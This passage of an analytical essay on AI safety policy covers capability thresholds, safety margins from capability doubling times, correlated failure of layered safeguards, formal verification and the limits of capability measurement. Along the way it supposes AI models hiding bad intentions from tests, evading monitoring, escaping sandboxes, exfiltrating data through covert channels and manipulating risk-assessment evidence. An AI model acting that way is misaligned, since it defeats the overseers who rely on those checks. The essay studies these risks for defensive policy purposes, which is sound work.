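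These conditions respond to something that has already happened, but evidence about capability often arrives late. Anthropic's policy therefore allows a forecast to meet one threshold, which concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. The company considers it met if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows what Anthropic told investors about this threshold. On 2 November 2026 the company admitted that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. Eight days later it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

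METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's unredacted figures for the summer. It calculated from them that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, against a threshold of 2, and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast avoids arguing over such a small difference, but outsiders cannot check the declaration because Anthropic has not published the forecasts.

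An expiry condition protects people only if something happens when it is met. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version lists planned measures for the research threshold, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. It also sets out stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safety measures, and otherwise leaves the decision open. By contrast, NIST's deadlines bind federal agencies regardless of what anyone else does.

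### How large must the margin be?

A developer who starts building a safeguard on the day a model becomes dangerous will be late by however long the work takes. The argument that the model is harmless therefore has to expire earlier, while the model is still well below the dangerous level. If capability doubles every d months and the safeguard takes L months, the margin must be at least

> 2^(L/d).

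In February 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, in 12 months. If a new safeguard takes 12 months to put in place, the inability argument must therefore expire while models are still limited to tasks about 5.9 times shorter than the dangerous one. For a dangerous operation that would take a skilled person 40 hours, that means the argument must expire once models can do tasks of about 7 hours.

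The answer depends heavily on both numbers:

| Capability doubles every | Safeguard takes 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold | 14-fold |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 5.9-fold |

The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that newer models had already exceeded its February trend, so the middle row may be too optimistic. The waiting time also includes the period before anyone notices that a model has passed the trigger. If a developer tests every six months, a model can pass the trigger just after one test, which extends a 12-month wait to 18 months.

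Testers will also miss some of what a model can do. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no team, however skilled, can draw out a model's abilities as fully as the internet will after release, so thresholds have to allow for more ability than testers could demonstrate. If users eventually get the model to do tasks twice as long as the testers managed, the 5.9-fold margin has to grow to almost 12-fold.

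Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of about this size, sixfold, between the models it tested and the dangerous level. It measured the buffer in effective compute rather than task length, so the two figures are not comparable. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict with its techniques how much room was left. It removed the number, and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 let a model go without stronger safeguards if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording accurately reflects the state of the science, but nobody could use it to show that a margin was too small.

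The calculation also assumes smooth growth. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, appeared fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. The assessment infers that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase, which tests at fourfold intervals might miss. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*. More frequent tests reveal a jump sooner, but they cannot provide the year needed to build a safeguard.

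Developers can gain time by slowing down. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, capability grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks. The delay therefore helps, but 1.2 is small compared with 5.9, and competitors can keep training in the meantime.

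A wide margin burdens an AI developer much more than a longer key burdens a user of RSA. A developer that applies a 5.9-fold margin has to restrict a model about a year before it becomes dangerous, and its customers lose the harmless uses they would have had in that time.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers also rely on several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, including sandboxing and monitoring, meant to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". A hybrid scheme does the same for encryption. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons.

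Suppose that each of two safeguards fails 5 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 cases. Now add an event that has a 2 percent chance of happening and defeats both, and suppose that otherwise they fail as before. The chance that both fail is

> 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.022,

which is about nine times higher. A third safeguard of the same quality would lower the figure only to 0.020 if the event defeats that one too. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so the developer would do better to work on that.

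Shor's algorithm breaks both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so the two share a cause of failure. For AI safeguards, the obvious candidate for a shared cause is greater capability. A more capable model is better at finding holes in a sandbox and is also harder to monitor and test.

Greater capability can make safeguards fail together even if it doesn't defeat every one outright. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is much more capable than its tests showed. If it is, each of two safeguards fails 41 percent of the time, and if it isn't, each fails 1 percent of the time. Each fails 5 percent of the time overall, and for any given level of capability the failures are independent. But the uncertainty about capability is enough to link them, so both fail together about 1.7 percent of the time, nearly seven times the 0.25 percent found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

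Anthropic's August 2026 report on its models has this weakness. It argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that other measures would probably limit the harm from misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. If they do, they could be better at hiding bad intentions from its tests and at evading its monitoring, so an error in the first claim would weaken the other two.

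The people who assess the safeguards can add another shared cause of failure if they rely on the same AI systems. The August report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment, analysts consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

Some safeguards depend much less on how capable the model is. OpenAI has decided to train its frontier models with no live internet access, and even a very capable model cannot use a connection that does not exist, although it may find one that the engineers overlooked. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from their sandboxes. Its September guidelines recommend using partly trained versions of the new model for this, so that the tests become harder as the model improves. These tests would give better evidence about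 shared causes of failure if the attacking models sometimes started with one layer already breached. The developer could then measure how often the next layer fails once the first has failed, instead of assuming that it fails as rarely as usual.

### Guarantees that need no limit on capability

The one-time pad is secure because its ciphertext gives an eavesdropper no information about the content of the message. A developer could similarly limit how much information an AI system can send. Suppose a laboratory asks a system which of four compounds to test next, and the system can reply only with a number from 1 to 4. Each answer carries at most two bits. However capable the system is, it would need at least 40,000 answers to send a 10-kilobyte program to the outside world, if it has no other channel, such as the timing of its answers.

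The guarantee covers only what the system can smuggle out, so the system could still recommend the wrong compound. The laboratory has also given up other work the system could have done, such as designing new compounds or explaining its choice.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, aims for guarantees that leave a system more useful. It combines three components:

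1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The system itself may be too complicated for anyone to understand. It could propose a plan for running a power grid, for instance, and operators would carry out the plan only if it came with a valid proof that no line would overload. Finding the proof may take great ability, but checking it does not, and a more capable system cannot make a sound checker accept an invalid proof. The guarantee has the form:

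> An approved plan causes a specified harm with probability at most ε, no matter what the AI system can compute, provided that the world model includes every way the plan could cause that harm.

This argument no longer assumes a limit on capability, but it does assume an accurate world model, which is hard to build. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to a mathematical model, not to the world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model accurately. Nobody has a model of the human body accurate enough to prove a new DNA sequence harmless, or a definition of manipulation precise enough for a proof about conversations.

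In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein reported a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof assumed that the processor works as described. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets from the traces a processor leaves when it runs instructions it predicts will be needed. The proof did not model those traces, so attackers could exploit them even though the theorem about seL4 remained true, as Rabin's did after Shor's algorithm.

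A more capable AI system is more likely to find such omissions, so the safety argument can still depend, unnoticed, on a limit to the system's capability through its world model. The power grid's operators rely on the system not knowing a way to cause a blackout that the engineers left out of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that a good world model may allow for many possibilities where the modellers are unsure. But the more possibilities it allows for, the fewer useful plans will pass.

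This approach therefore seems promising for well-understood machinery and software but out of reach for a general assistant. The proofs themselves are getting easier to produce. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4 took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. AI systems can now write long formal proofs, though people still have to check the specification.

### What if nobody can measure the limit?

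An expiry rule and a margin both seem to require a reliable measurement of capability, and developers often lack one. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

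This is a serious problem for the margin. Suppose the 5.9-fold margin applies to METR's scale. If the danger level were 94 hours, the argument would have to expire at 16 hours, the limit of what METR can measure. Nobody could reliably tell whether an argument with a higher danger level had expired, and one with a lower level should already have expired for a model like Mythos Preview.

Other measures also have defects. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would rest mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. NPR's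 *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors there is "no assurance" that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

An expiry rule can work without an accurate figure if it puts the burden of proof on the developer. The rule can require the argument to lapse when tests can no longer show that the model is below the limit, for example because they have run out of difficult tasks. OpenAI applied this rule when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Developers can also test for particular dangerous acts, such as breaking out of a hardened browser, without placing the model on a general scale. A success shows that the model can perform the act, while a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may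 have needed better tools or may not have tried.

This reply works for the expiry rule but not for the margin, which still requires a number. The rule also has a drawback, because the worse the tests are, the more often an argument will lapse for a model that is in fact harmless. In February 2026 Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to settle such doubts in its own favour, so the rule works best if someone without a stake in the release decides whether the evidence is good enough.
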